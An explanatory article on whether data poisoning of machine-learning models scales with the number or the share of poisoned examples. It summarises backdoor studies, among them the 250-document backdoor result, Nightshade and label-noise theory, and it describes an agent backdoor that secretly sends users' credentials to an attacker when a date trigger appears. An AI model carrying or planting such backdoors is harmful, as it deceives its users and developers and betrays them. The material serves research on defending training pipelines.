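# Absolute counts versus proportions as the unit of threat in AI safety

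## What does it mean to measure a threat by count or by proportion?

Researchers who study attacks on machine-learning systems state the size of a threat as a count or a proportion. A count is the number of bad items, such as 250 malicious web pages, three dishonest raters, or one faulty machine. A proportion is their share of the total, such as 0.1% of the training text, a tenth of the raters, or a third of the machines. For a system of fixed size, the choice hardly matters, because anyone who knows the total can convert one figure into the other. When the system grows, adding honest material makes the attacker's job harder if the attack requires control of a certain share, but gives no protection if it requires only a certain number of bad items.

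### Training, poisoning and backdoors

Most of the argument over units concerns the data models learn from. A *training set* is the collection of examples a developer uses to adjust a model's *parameters*, the internal numbers that determine its output. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection, much of it scraped from the public web. Developers measure that text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *Fine-tuning* then uses a much smaller set, such as questions paired with good answers, to fit the model to a particular job.

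*Poisoning* is interference with this process. In data poisoning, the form that matters most here, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. This can create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular *trigger*. In an example from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a model writes normally until the word SUDO appears in angle brackets, and then produces gibberish. Ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally for a tester who does not know the trigger.

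The *poison count*, *k*, is the number of training examples that the attacker controls, and *N* is the number of examples in the whole training set. The *poisoning rate* is *k*/*N*. Both quantities can be measured in documents or tokens, and the two versions can differ a good deal when poisoned documents are unusually long or short. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning* (2025) reports that replacing 0.001% of training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* gives the size of one of these attacks, on vaccines, as 0.001% of the data, one million tokens out of 100 billion, and 2,000 articles. The attack sounds negligible as a percentage but laborious as 2,000 articles, although the research team generated 150,000 articles in a day.

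### What 0.1% costs the attacker

How much text a model is trained on depends partly on its size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and text. They concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. That ratio, 20 tokens per parameter, became a rule of thumb. Under it, a 600-million-parameter model is trained on 12 billion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion.

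Suppose that an attack needs 0.1% of the tokens. That is the figure Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite from earlier work as typical of the percentage approach. The poisoned documents in their own experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, so the attacker's workload is

12 billion × 0.001 ÷ 1,680 ≈ 7,100 documents for the smaller model, and

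260 billion × 0.001 ÷ 1,680 ≈ 155,000 documents for the larger.

An attacker who needs a fixed number of documents does the same work in both cases. Souly and colleagues found that 250 were enough for one simple backdoor at either size. The two assumptions therefore lead to opposite forecasts of how the threat changes as training data grows. If an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the data, growth protects the model, because the attacker has to add more poisoned documents to maintain that share. If it depends on the number of poisoned documents, the attacker's task stays the same while the developer takes in text from more sources, any of which might carry the poison.

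The gap is wider in practice than the 20-to-1 rule suggests. That ratio gives the best model for a given training budget, but small models take little compute to run, and developers deliberately train them well past that ratio, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) compares 257 models whose developers disclose both parameter and token counts. Among the standard "dense" models, the median is about 6,800 tokens per parameter for those with fewer than one billion parameters, and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion. At the top end, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, pretrained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens. The table applies the same calculation to each case.

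| Training run | Training tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, 20 tokens each | 12 billion | 7,100 |
| 13 billion parameters, 20 tokens each | 260 billion | 155,000 |
| 600 million parameters, 6,800 tokens each | 4.1 trillion | 2.4 million |
| 13 billion parameters, 210 tokens each | 2.7 trillion | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 32 trillion | 19 million |

At the median ratios, the smaller model has the bigger training set, so a model's size alone is a poor guide to *N*. Nobody is likely to slip 19 million documents past a developer. An analyst who assumes that poisoning takes 0.1% of the data can therefore reasonably conclude that it is no longer a threat, so it matters a lot whether the assumption is true.

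The choice of unit also affects what researchers can learn from an experiment. Since *k* is the rate multiplied by *N*, a researcher who holds the rate fixed while enlarging the training set also raises the count. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter. They mixed in text that favoured one brand over a rival. With the poison at 0.001% of tokens, the pretrained model's preference for the favoured brand rose by 3.0 percentage points at the smallest size and by 11.2 at the largest. The larger models may have been more suggestible at a given rate, or they may have shifted more because they had seen more poison, about 520,000 tokens at the largest size against 26,000 at the smallest. The experiment cannot separate these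 explanations, and was not designed to. At 0.1%, the difference between sizes nearly disappeared, with every model shifting by 19 to 21 points, perhaps because even the smallest had seen so much poison that more would have had little further effect.

### Reach, need and detection

Discussions of poisoning often conflate three quantities that can't be inferred from one another: the share of the data an attacker can reach, the number of examples the attack needs, and the number the defender can miss.

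Reach is naturally a share, since it depends on how the developer collects data and on who can write to the sources. Graf and colleagues estimated it for comment sections on ordinary websites. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and found comments on 3.4% of them. When they replaced those comments with poison in copies of the pages, 71.9% of the insertions remained after the pages were stripped down to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%. That is small, but Wikipedia, the target of earlier work, makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open training corpus whose filters they used. Attackers can also buy reach. Poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million captioned images, could cost about $60, according to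 *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026).

An attacker who needs *n* documents in the final corpus, when each attempt has probability *p* of getting there, must make about *n*/*p* attempts. For 250 documents at 0.13%, that is roughly 190,000 pages. But most of those attempts would fail only because the page has no comment section. An attacker who skips such pages succeeds about 4% of the time on the same figures and needs about 6,300. Both page counts come from simulated insertions and one set of filters, and a live site with good spam protection would raise them.

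Anthropic has argued that the attacker's main difficulty was always access. It notes that anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page could simply make that page longer. If so, learning that an attack needs few documents helps attackers little. The comment-section estimate weakens this argument somewhat, because it describes a way to get poisoned text into training data without special access.

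A small, fixed number of poisoned documents is also harder for a defender to find in a large dataset than a fixed proportion. Suppose, for simplicity, that every document in the earlier 260-billion-token training set is 1,680 tokens long, which makes about 155 million documents. A reviewer who reads 10,000 at random should expect to find ten poisoned ones if the attacker controls 0.1% of the set. If the attacker has placed only 250, the expected number is 0.016, so only about one such review in sixty would find any. Automatic filters face a similar difficulty. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of attacks and defences for the US standards agency NIST, that cleaning the data works better when the poison is a relatively large fraction of it.

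It is hard to judge even a good filter without knowing whether an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the training data. Suppose an attacker has placed 155,000 poisoned documents, making up 0.1% of the data, and a filter removes 99% of them, leaving 1,550. If the attack needs 0.1% of the data, the attacker now has only a hundredth of the documents required, but if it needs 250 documents, the attacker still has about six times as many as necessary.

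### The choice of denominator

A proportion depends on the total used to calculate it, so analysts who appear to disagree about how much poisoned data an attack requires have often divided by different totals.

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) argues that poisoning an image generator is easier than the size of its training set suggests. Earlier work had found that poisoning an image classifier required 5% to 20% of the training data. Image generators learn from hundreds of millions of pictures, so poisoning that proportion seemed impractical. But an attacker who wants to corrupt a model's idea of a dog competes mainly with pictures of dogs. In one standard set of 600 million captioned images, "dog" accounts for about 0.1% and "fantasy" for 0.04%, or some 240,000 images. The team could control what a leading generator drew for a single prompt with fewer than 100 carefully optimised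 poisoned images.

Dividing by the data on one topic is closer to the mechanism than dividing by all the data, but it requires deciding where the topic ends. Shan and colleagues found the word "portrait" in the captions of 0.17% of the images. When they included images captioned with related words, the figure was 3.28%, nineteen times as high. For "fantasy", it rose only from 0.040% to 0.047%. The same hundred poisoned images are therefore a very different share of the relevant data depending on the word and on how broadly the topic is defined.

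The proportion of poisoned data also depends on how much of the training is measured, so a single attack can have several correct poisoning rates. A model learns from its training set in *batches*, small groups of examples, and adjusts its parameters after each one. In one set of experiments, Souly and colleagues varied how much of a poisoned batch was poison (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth). With 50% poison in every fifth batch, the poisoning rate is 50% within a poisoned batch and 10% over any five steps. After 100 steps of that and 1,700 steps of clean training, the rate over the whole run is about 0.6%.

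Voting works the same way. Suppose a company employs a thousand raters to judge a model's answers, and each case is decided by a majority vote of three of them. Two colluding raters are only 0.2% of the workforce, but they cast two thirds of the votes on any case assigned to both of them.

Papers sometimes repeat a percentage from earlier work without stating its denominator. Souly and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, write that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens and so poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a predecessor of the corpus above. That implies that Wikipedia supplies around 4% of Dolma, some sixty times the share that Graf and colleagues give for Dolma 3. The differences between the two editions, and between counting tokens and counting documents, probably don't explain a gap that large. Neither percentage is safe to reuse without checking what it is a percentage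 of.

### Different harms, different units

The right unit may depend on the attacker's aim, even for one model and one training set. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish several aims. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything, and who can only attach wrong labels to examples, may need to poison a large percentage of the data. Changing the model's answer on a few chosen inputs can take only several poisoned examples. The count often matters more than the share for a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, as *SilentCall* (2026) found for backdoors fine-tuned into models that operate software tools. Attacks on a subpopulation, meaning all the inputs of one type, need a small number of poisoned examples, but that number grows in proportion to the size of the subpopulation. The threat is then a proportion of that group, which is much smaller than the whole training set.

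Whether leaked answers change a ranking also depends on the distance between neighbours. If two models are half a percentage point apart on a test of 1,000 questions, the gap is five questions. Leaked answers to six questions (0.6% of the test) can then put the lower model ahead, provided it would otherwise have got those six wrong. If the models were ten points apart, the same six answers would not change their order.

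## When does the damage follow the share of bad data?

Damage follows the share of bad data when a system pools all its data into one result and limits how far any single item can move that result. The simplest case is an average of bounded values. If an attacker changes *k* of *N* values by at most *M* each, the mean moves by at most *kM*/*N*. On a scale from 0 to 100, ten false scores among 10,000 can shift the average by at most 0.1 points, and ten among a million can shift it by at most 0.001.

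This protection depends on the limit *M*. If the form accepts any number, a single entry of 100 million among the 10,000 scores raises the average by about 10,000.

The median, the middle value when all the values are sorted, needs no such limit. Ten false scores among 10,000 can move it by at most ten places in the ordering, however extreme they are. Attackers must control half the values to push it as far as they like. Statisticians call the smallest share of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth its *breakdown point*. It is one half for the median and 1/*N*, a single value out of *N*, for the mean. A trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest 10% before averaging, breaks down at about 10%. Engineers who train one model across many machines use similar rules to combine the machines' updates.

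An estimate can be badly wrong well before it breaks down. If the clean values follow a bell curve and every bad value lies above them, 10% bad data raises the median by 0.14 standard deviations, 20% by 0.32 and 40% by 0.97. These shifts are the same for a thousand values as for a billion.

The standard model of such data goes back to Peter Huber's 1964 paper *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*. Each example comes from a clean source *P* with probability 1 − ε and from some other source *Q*, which may be anything, with probability ε. The data then follow the mixture (1 − ε)*P* + ε*Q*. Collecting more data gives a more precise estimate of the mixture but doesn't bring the mixture closer to *P*. If values from *Q* are on average 10 units too high and ε is 5%, the sample mean is on average half a unit too high at any *N*.

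Huber's model assumes that bad examples keep arriving in proportion to good ones. This is reasonable for a sensor that fails one time in twenty, or a labelling firm whose staff make mistakes at a steady rate. The assumption fails for an attacker who plants 250 documents and stops, because the share of bad data, ε, then falls as the total number of examples, *N*, rises.

### Bad data and chance

Even an average of honest values is usually slightly off, because any sample is partly luck. The typical error is σ/√*N*, where σ is the standard deviation of the *N* values. If *k* of the values are bad and each is off by up to *M*, they can add an error of up to *kM*/*N*. The two errors are equal when *k* = (σ/*M*)√*N*, or about √*N* if *M* and σ are about the same size. As the dataset grows, the number of bad values needed to outweigh chance therefore rises, but their share of the data falls. In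 that case, the threshold is about 100 bad values in 10,000 (1%), and about 10,000 in 100 million (0.01%).

Whether that threshold matters depends on how close the decision is. The shift that √*N* bad values can cause also shrinks, from 1% of *M* in the first case to 0.01% in the second, and most users of an average would never notice it. But even a small shift can change the result of a close vote. If 10,000 people each vote by tossing a coin, the typical gap between the two sides is around 100 votes, so a bloc of a few hundred will usually decide the result. With 100 million such voters, a bloc of a few tens of thousands will usually be enough.

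Theoretical work on poisoning has a similar result. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) cites an attack that provably works by replacing roughly √*N* of the *N* training examples, provided the attacker already has a reasonable chance of success without doing anything. It also cites a proof that a defence exists whenever the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than *N*. Both results can hold because changing an outcome that was already uncertain may have little effect on a model's overall accuracy.

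### Random errors in labels

Many models learn from labeled examples, such as a photograph marked "cat". Labels are often wrong, and whether a few wrong ones matter depends first on how the learning algorithm handles them.

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, began with a learner that accepts only a rule consistent with every example it has seen. They imagined a customs official who searches travellers to learn how to recognise smugglers on sight. The official wants to be 98% sure of finding a rule that is right at least 80% of the time. With 1,000 candidate rules, their formula gives about 55 searches. But if the official overlooks one hidden stash, there may be no rule that fits all the examples, so a single mislabelled example can defeat this learner, however small its share of the data.

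Their remedy was to choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Suppose each label flips independently with probability η. The correct rule then disagrees with the labels at rate η. A rule that is wrong on a share *d* of inputs disagrees at rate η + *d*(1 − 2η), a gap of *d*(1 − 2η). For a rule that is wrong on a fifth of inputs, the gap is 0.20 with clean labels and 0.12 when a fifth of the labels are wrong. The number of examples needed to detect a gap reliably is proportional to one over the gap squared. Random flips therefore multiply the data required by 1/(1 − 2η)², so *N* noisy labels are about as useful as *N*(1 − 2η)² clean ones.

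| Share of labels flipped at random | Clean labels worth as much as 10,000 noisy ones |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6,400 |
| 20% | 3,600 |
| 30% | 1,600 |
| 40% | 400 |
| 45% | 100 |
| 50% | 0 |

If fewer than half the labels are flipped, a developer can make up the loss by collecting more labels of the same poor quality. Adding clean labels works even better. If a set of 10,000 labels has 2,000 wrong ones and the developer adds 90,000 clean labels, the flip rate falls from 20% to 2% and the whole set is worth about 92,000 clean labels.

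Neural networks can tolerate large amounts of random label noise. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added randomly labelled images to a correctly labelled set. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a network still classified more than 90% of test digits correctly after training on 100 random labels for every clean one. Only about 11 in 101 training labels were then correct, compared with about 10 if all had been random. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 85% with ten random labels per clean one. Random errors in a batch roughly cancel, which leaves a weak signal in favour of the correct labels.

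The network needed more clean data as the share of random labels rose. To reach 90% on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. The two-label formula, extended loosely to ten classes, gives a similar answer. With α random labels per clean one, only 1/(1 + α) of the labels carry a signal. Squaring that share makes *n* clean labels in the mixture worth about *n*/(1 + α) clean labels on their own. That comes to 182 in the first case and 196 in the second, which are nearly equal.

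Rolnick and colleagues also found that the damage varies with what the bad examples contain, even when the number and share of wrong labels are the same. Mislabelled photographs from a different collection did about half as much harm as mislabelled photographs from CIFAR-10 itself, and images of pure static did none.

More recent experiments use language models and find that bad data does more harm. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), Khan and Misri fine-tuned a model that picks one of several named options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. A language model had written and labelled the 2,818 training examples. Accuracy was 86.9% with the original labels, 86.7% with 10% of them replaced at random, 83.5% with 20% and 78.1% with 40%. They estimated that the full set with 20% random errors was as useful as about 1,098 clean examples,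 or 39% of its size. Half the set with the same error rate was worth 34% of its own size. The similar reduction at both sizes is consistent with the share mattering, although each figure comes from a single training run. Both figures are close to the formula's 36%, but this is probably luck, since many of the questions had more than two options.

They then replaced 20% of the labels with the option the model was most likely to confuse with the original. Accuracy fell to 79.4%, and the set was only as useful as about 455 clean examples. The share of wrong labels was the same as with random errors, but the errors no longer cancelled out. On a twelve-option question, 20% random errors leave the right answer with 80% of the labels and each wrong answer with under 2%. When all the errors go to one wrong answer, that answer has 20%.

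The damage seems to depend on how far the correct label outnumbers the most common wrong one. Rolnick and colleagues biased their errors towards particular digits and saw little extra harm until the most common wrong label appeared almost as often as the correct one. They had far more data than Khan and Misri, which may be why a smaller margin did so little harm.

Label errors also do more harm than sloppy text. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that wrong labels on 40% of examples did the most damage on every task and model tested, while typing errors mostly improved accuracy slightly.

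The same arithmetic applies when a program marks the answers. In one common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a checker tests its answers, and training reinforces those that pass. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses the effect of checker mistakes. The result depends on *J*, the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If it accepts 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, *J* is 0.3, and the model still learns, but more slowly. If *J* is negative, wrong answers become more common until they dominate. In experiments on programming problems, the boundary between these outcomes was at zero, as the theory predicts. When the checker rejects correct answers and accepts wrong ones at the same rate η, *J* is 1 − 2η, the same quantity as in Angluin and Laird's analysis.

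### Errors that all fall in one place

Correct examples easily outvote random errors because the errors are spread across all the inputs, but an adversary can concentrate them. In the *malicious noise* model from learning theory, an adversary who knows the task chooses both the input and the label for some share of the examples. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that no learner can guarantee a target error of ε once the adversary's share reaches ε/(1 + ε).

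To see where the formula comes from, suppose that one kind of input makes up 1% of the clean data and that the learner must get its overall error below 1%. It must then label that kind of input correctly. An adversary who controls 99 of 10,000 examples leaves 9,901 clean ones, about 99 of which are of that kind. If the adversary uses all 99 of its examples to show that input with the opposite label, the learner sees about 99 labels each way and can only guess. With 100 million examples, the adversary needs about 990,000 to force the same tie. The threshold is therefore a share of the data, but only about 1%, whereas the learner could tolerate random flips at any rate below 50%.

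*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can reach any accuracy under random flips given enough data, whereas under adversarial noise the error essentially cannot fall below the noise rate. For the usual strategy of minimising disagreements, *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* gives a minimum number of examples that quadruples each time the gap between the noise rate and the threshold halves.

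These are worst-case results. Mahloujifar et al. (2018) point out that Kearns and Li's proof relies on a carefully chosen distribution of data, such as one in which 1% of the data is an easy target for the adversary. Without such a target, an adversary may need a larger share of bad data.

Concentrated errors can also arise without an adversary. A labelling firm might label 100,000 animal photographs correctly except for huskies, which its staff often mistake for wolves. If 600 of the 1,000 husky photographs are mislabelled, the overall error rate is 0.6%, and the set is equivalent to about 97,600 clean labels under the formula for random flips. But a model trained on it will label most huskies as wolves. Adding 900,000 correctly labelled photographs of other animals cuts the error rate to 0.06% but probably does very little to improve the model's accuracy on huskies. Adding just over 200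 correctly labelled husky photographs would give the right label a majority.

The averaging argument fails here because the model learns something closer to a separate average for each kind of input, each with its own *N*. Wang and colleagues analyse an extreme case in which one input's label gives no information about any other's, so a learner can only memorise. With 1,000 equally common inputs, poisoning on the order of 0.1% of the training set is enough to stop the learner from finding the right answer for one of them. In real data, the labels of similar inputs do give information about each other, and how much they give determines how well clean examples of one kind can protect another.

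### Loss of quality on ordinary text

For a language model, the closest thing to an overall average is how well it predicts ordinary text, usually measured by *perplexity*, which is lower when predictions are better. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, with varying shares of poisoned text. The poison was short conversations in which a fixed trigger led to either gibberish or a switch into French. They compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of a matching model trained without poison, and did not consider whether the trigger worked. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law, *C*ε*ᵃ*, where ε is the poisoned share of tokens and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to each set of runs.

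Surprisingly, *a* was not a whole number. A simple argument suggests it should be 2. Training on clean data ideally ends at a minimum of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. A small share ε of poison shifts the model's parameters by a distance proportional to ε. Near a smooth minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance, so it should rise as ε². Cutting the poison from 1% to 0.1% would then reduce the damage a hundredfold, compared with tenfold if the exponent were 1.

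Halder and colleagues proved that any sufficiently smooth model of this kind gives whole-number exponents, generally 2. To explain fractional exponents, they built a simplified regression model in which rare examples carry much of the useful information. A learner that caps the influence of extreme examples limits the poison's effect but loses some of that information, and the best compromise produces a fractional exponent.

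The exponent in their model also depends on how much clean data there is for each parameter. When clean data are plentiful, each parameter receives many clean examples, which dilute the little poison it gets. When clean data are scarce, one poisoned example can dominate a parameter, and ε determines how many parameters are hit. For one setting of the model, the exponent is 1 when clean data are plentiful and 0.5 when they are scarce. With an exponent of 0.5, a tenfold cut in poison would reduce the damage only about threefold. Halder and colleagues hypothesize that limited training time has a similar effect in language models. In their training runs, the fitted exponent drifted during training and was higher for larger models at the end of the planned budget.

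These curves are weaker evidence that damage follows the share of bad data than they appear to be. Each one compares models trained on about the same number of tokens, so the count of bad examples rises with the share. To separate the two, an experiment has to vary the share and the size of the training set independently.

In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) trained small language models on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens, and at each size corrupted between 0% and 50% of the documents by replacing half the words in them with random ones. A single formula fitted all three sizes. In it, the part of the loss that more data can reduce grows by the same factor for a given share of corrupted documents, whatever the size of the dataset. For this kind of random damage, then, the unit is the share. Scale still helped at a fixed share, and on their fitted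 figures ten times as much text cut the extra loss from corruption by about 60%.

Subramanyam and colleagues overstate how robust models are to corrupted data. They concluded that models are more robust than theory predicts because their fitted exponents for data quality were about 0.17 for a translation task and 0.40 for language modelling, against theoretical values of 1 or 2. But the fitted exponents describe the loss, while the theoretical ones describe the amount of useful data. Dividing the fitted exponents by the corresponding exponents for data volume (0.25 and 0.40) makes the two comparable and gives about 0.7 for translation and 1.0 for language modelling. An exponent of about 1.0 means that corrupting a quarter of the documents did about as much harm as deleting them.

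### Two attacks on the same images

Developers can measure a loss of general quality, but an attacker may not want to cause one. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared two attacks on the same training data, 8,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST and 8,000 images of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. In the first attack, they gave 5%, 10% or 20% of the images a random wrong label. In the second, they stamped a small white square in the corner of the same share of images and labelled them all as class 0. The table gives the results on the digits for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier that was 90.05% accurate without poison.

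| Share poisoned | Accuracy after label flipping | Accuracy after backdoor | Attack success rate of backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87.65% | 90.10% | 98.56% |
| 10% | 85.90% | 89.80% | 98.89% |
| 20% | 83.00% | 89.80% | 98.84% |

Label flipping did more damage as its share grew. The backdoor left accuracy almost unchanged and worked nearly every time at all three doses. The contrast was less clear in other cases. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point of accuracy to label flipping on either set of images, and one backdoored linear model lost 3.3 points on the clothing images.

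The difference comes from how many clean images conflict with each poisoned one. A "7" labelled "2" conflicts with hundreds of correctly labelled sevens, but a digit with a white square in the corner conflicts with very few images, because hardly any clean image has the square. Adding more ordinary digits would not change that. The smallest number of poisoned images tested was 400, which already worked so well that quadrupling it made almost no difference, so the experiment cannot show how few would have been enough.

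## How many documents does it take to plant a backdoor in a language model?

Souly and colleagues reported in October 2025 that planting one simple backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters takes more than 100 documents and at most 250.

Earlier studies of pretraining set the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (Yiming Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the data could plant several kinds of backdoor. But models of every size were trained on the same number of tokens, so 0.1% was also the same amount of poison each time. The results therefore fit a threshold number of documents as well as a threshold percentage.

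### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues held the number of poisoned documents fixed while the clean data grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran every version three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

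The poisoned documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. Anthropic, which took part in the study, explains that researchers can measure this behaviour directly, right after pretraining. To reliably test a backdoor that produces insecure code, for example, they must first fine-tune the model to write code.

The team measured gibberish by its perplexity. If a model gives the *T* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_T, the perplexity is

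exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*_T) / *T*).

A model that gave every token a probability of 1/50 would have a perplexity of 50. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the average perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the average by more than 50, since the text was noticeably worse by then. This measure is less direct than an attack success rate because an average doesn't show how many of the 300 continuations turned to gibberish.

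No model learned the backdoor from 100 poisoned documents, but models of every size learned it from 250, and the trigger then raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack still worked when the poisoning rate was 22 times lower.

The smallest model had the weakest backdoor, although poisoned documents made up the largest share of its training data. On Anthropic's charts, 250 poisoned documents raised its perplexity by about 240 by the end of training, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest models. With 500 documents, all four sizes ended with increases between about 355 and 460. The larger models also seem to have learned the backdoor from fewer documents. Perplexity began to climb after 100 to 125 poisoned documents at 7 and 13 billion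 parameters, whereas the 600-million-parameter model needed roughly 150 to 250. The 100 documents used in the smallest runs may have been only slightly too few.

This pattern could arise even if clean data dilutes the poison, because larger models generally learn more from each example and the two effects might cancel out. That would make no difference to an attacker as long as developers enlarged models and datasets together. But developers now train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, and for those models it matters whether clean data alone offers protection.

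The runs on half and double the usual data address this because they vary the amount of clean data without changing the model. The 600-million-parameter model learned the backdoor after training on about the same number of poisoned documents whether its dataset held 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. The 2-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern between 20 and 80 billion tokens. This is better evidence for a fixed count than the comparison across model sizes, but it covers only a fourfold range. At the current median ratio of tokens to parameters for small models, a 600-million-parameter model would train on about 170 times as much text as Souly and colleagues used in their largest run at that size. DeepSeek-V4's 32 trillion training tokens are more than 120 times the 260 billion they used for their biggest model.

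### Examples or training steps?

To test a wider range of poisoning rates, the team used Pythia, a family of open models with published copies saved throughout training. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter version from halfway through its training and trained it for 300 more steps (one batch each), with between 0.1% and 5% of the data poisoned. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger.

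At every poisoning rate, the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far. A run at 0.1% took longer to reach a given number than a run at 5%. This fiftyfold comparison covers only the early part of learning, though, because with 1,024 examples in a batch, 300 steps at 0.1% contain about 300 poisoned examples. A run at 5% reaches that number in six steps.

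The amount of clean training beforehand made little difference either. The team took copies of the model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of ordinary training and trained each on fully poisoned batches, with the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) held constant. All three had a strong backdoor after four poisoned batches.

When the team put more poisoned examples in each poisoned batch, the model needed more of them in total, but only slightly fewer steps. Changing how often the poisoned batches appeared did not have this effect. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, in which case fifty poisoned examples in one batch would have less effect than fifty spread over fifty batches. They leave that question to future work.

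In a realistic attack on pretraining, the number of poisoned documents is nearly the same as the number of batches that contain one. If the 13-billion-parameter model had trained with Pythia's batch size, its data would have filled about 124,000 batches. If 250 poisoned documents were scattered among them at random, the chance that any two would share a batch is only about one in five. The difference matters more in fine-tuning, where a developer may train for only a few hundred steps.

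### A hundred times more fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so the team could vary the amount of clean data over a much wider range. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They did the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and also taught it to switch to German. The datasets contained 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

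In each case, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data. For the German backdoor, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whatever the size of the dataset. Those counts are 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. The largest dataset was expensive to train on, so most of its results come from a single run.

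A formula that the team fitted to the Llama results shows how weak the effect of clean data was. With *k* poisoned examples among *N*, the attack success rate was approximately

0.86 × *N*^(−0.86^*k*).

As *k* grows, 0.86^*k* shrinks towards zero and *N* has less effect on the success rate. To keep that rate constant as *N* rises, 0.86^*k* × ln *N* must stay the same. The attacker therefore needs three or four more poisoned examples when *N* goes from 1,000 to 100,000, and about two more for a further hundredfold increase. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes in their data could have produced a different equation, so the second figure, which is an extrapolation, is unreliable.

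Changing the learning rate affected the number of poisoned examples needed much more than a hundredfold increase in clean data did. With GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1,000 examples, lowering the rate to a sixteenth of its highest setting raised the number from 20 to 90. The threshold therefore depends partly on the developer's choice of training settings.

The fine-tuning results give limited evidence about dilution because of the makeup of the clean data. Most of the clean data in the refusal experiment was harmless instructions. The rest was harmful requests followed by refusals, which bear more directly on the backdoor, but their number always matched the number of poisoned examples. The hundredfold increase was therefore in harmless instructions, and the experiment does not show how a hundredfold increase in refusals would have affected the backdoor.

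The order of the data mattered too. When all the poisoned examples came at the end of fine-tuning, the attack on Llama needed fewer of them in a dataset of 1,000 examples than in one of 10,000. Extra clean data did make the attack harder in that case, and the team had no good explanation for it.

### A threshold of 750

The next test, in *SilentCall*, used a more complicated backdoor in an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. When the system date is in a particular year, the agent does what the user asked but also runs a command that sends the user's credentials to an attacker. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, with between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. They counted a run as successful if the backdoor worked on at least 90% of triggered requests.

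No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up almost half the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Near the threshold, success depended partly on chance. Four runs with the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, differing only in their random seed, had attack success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%.

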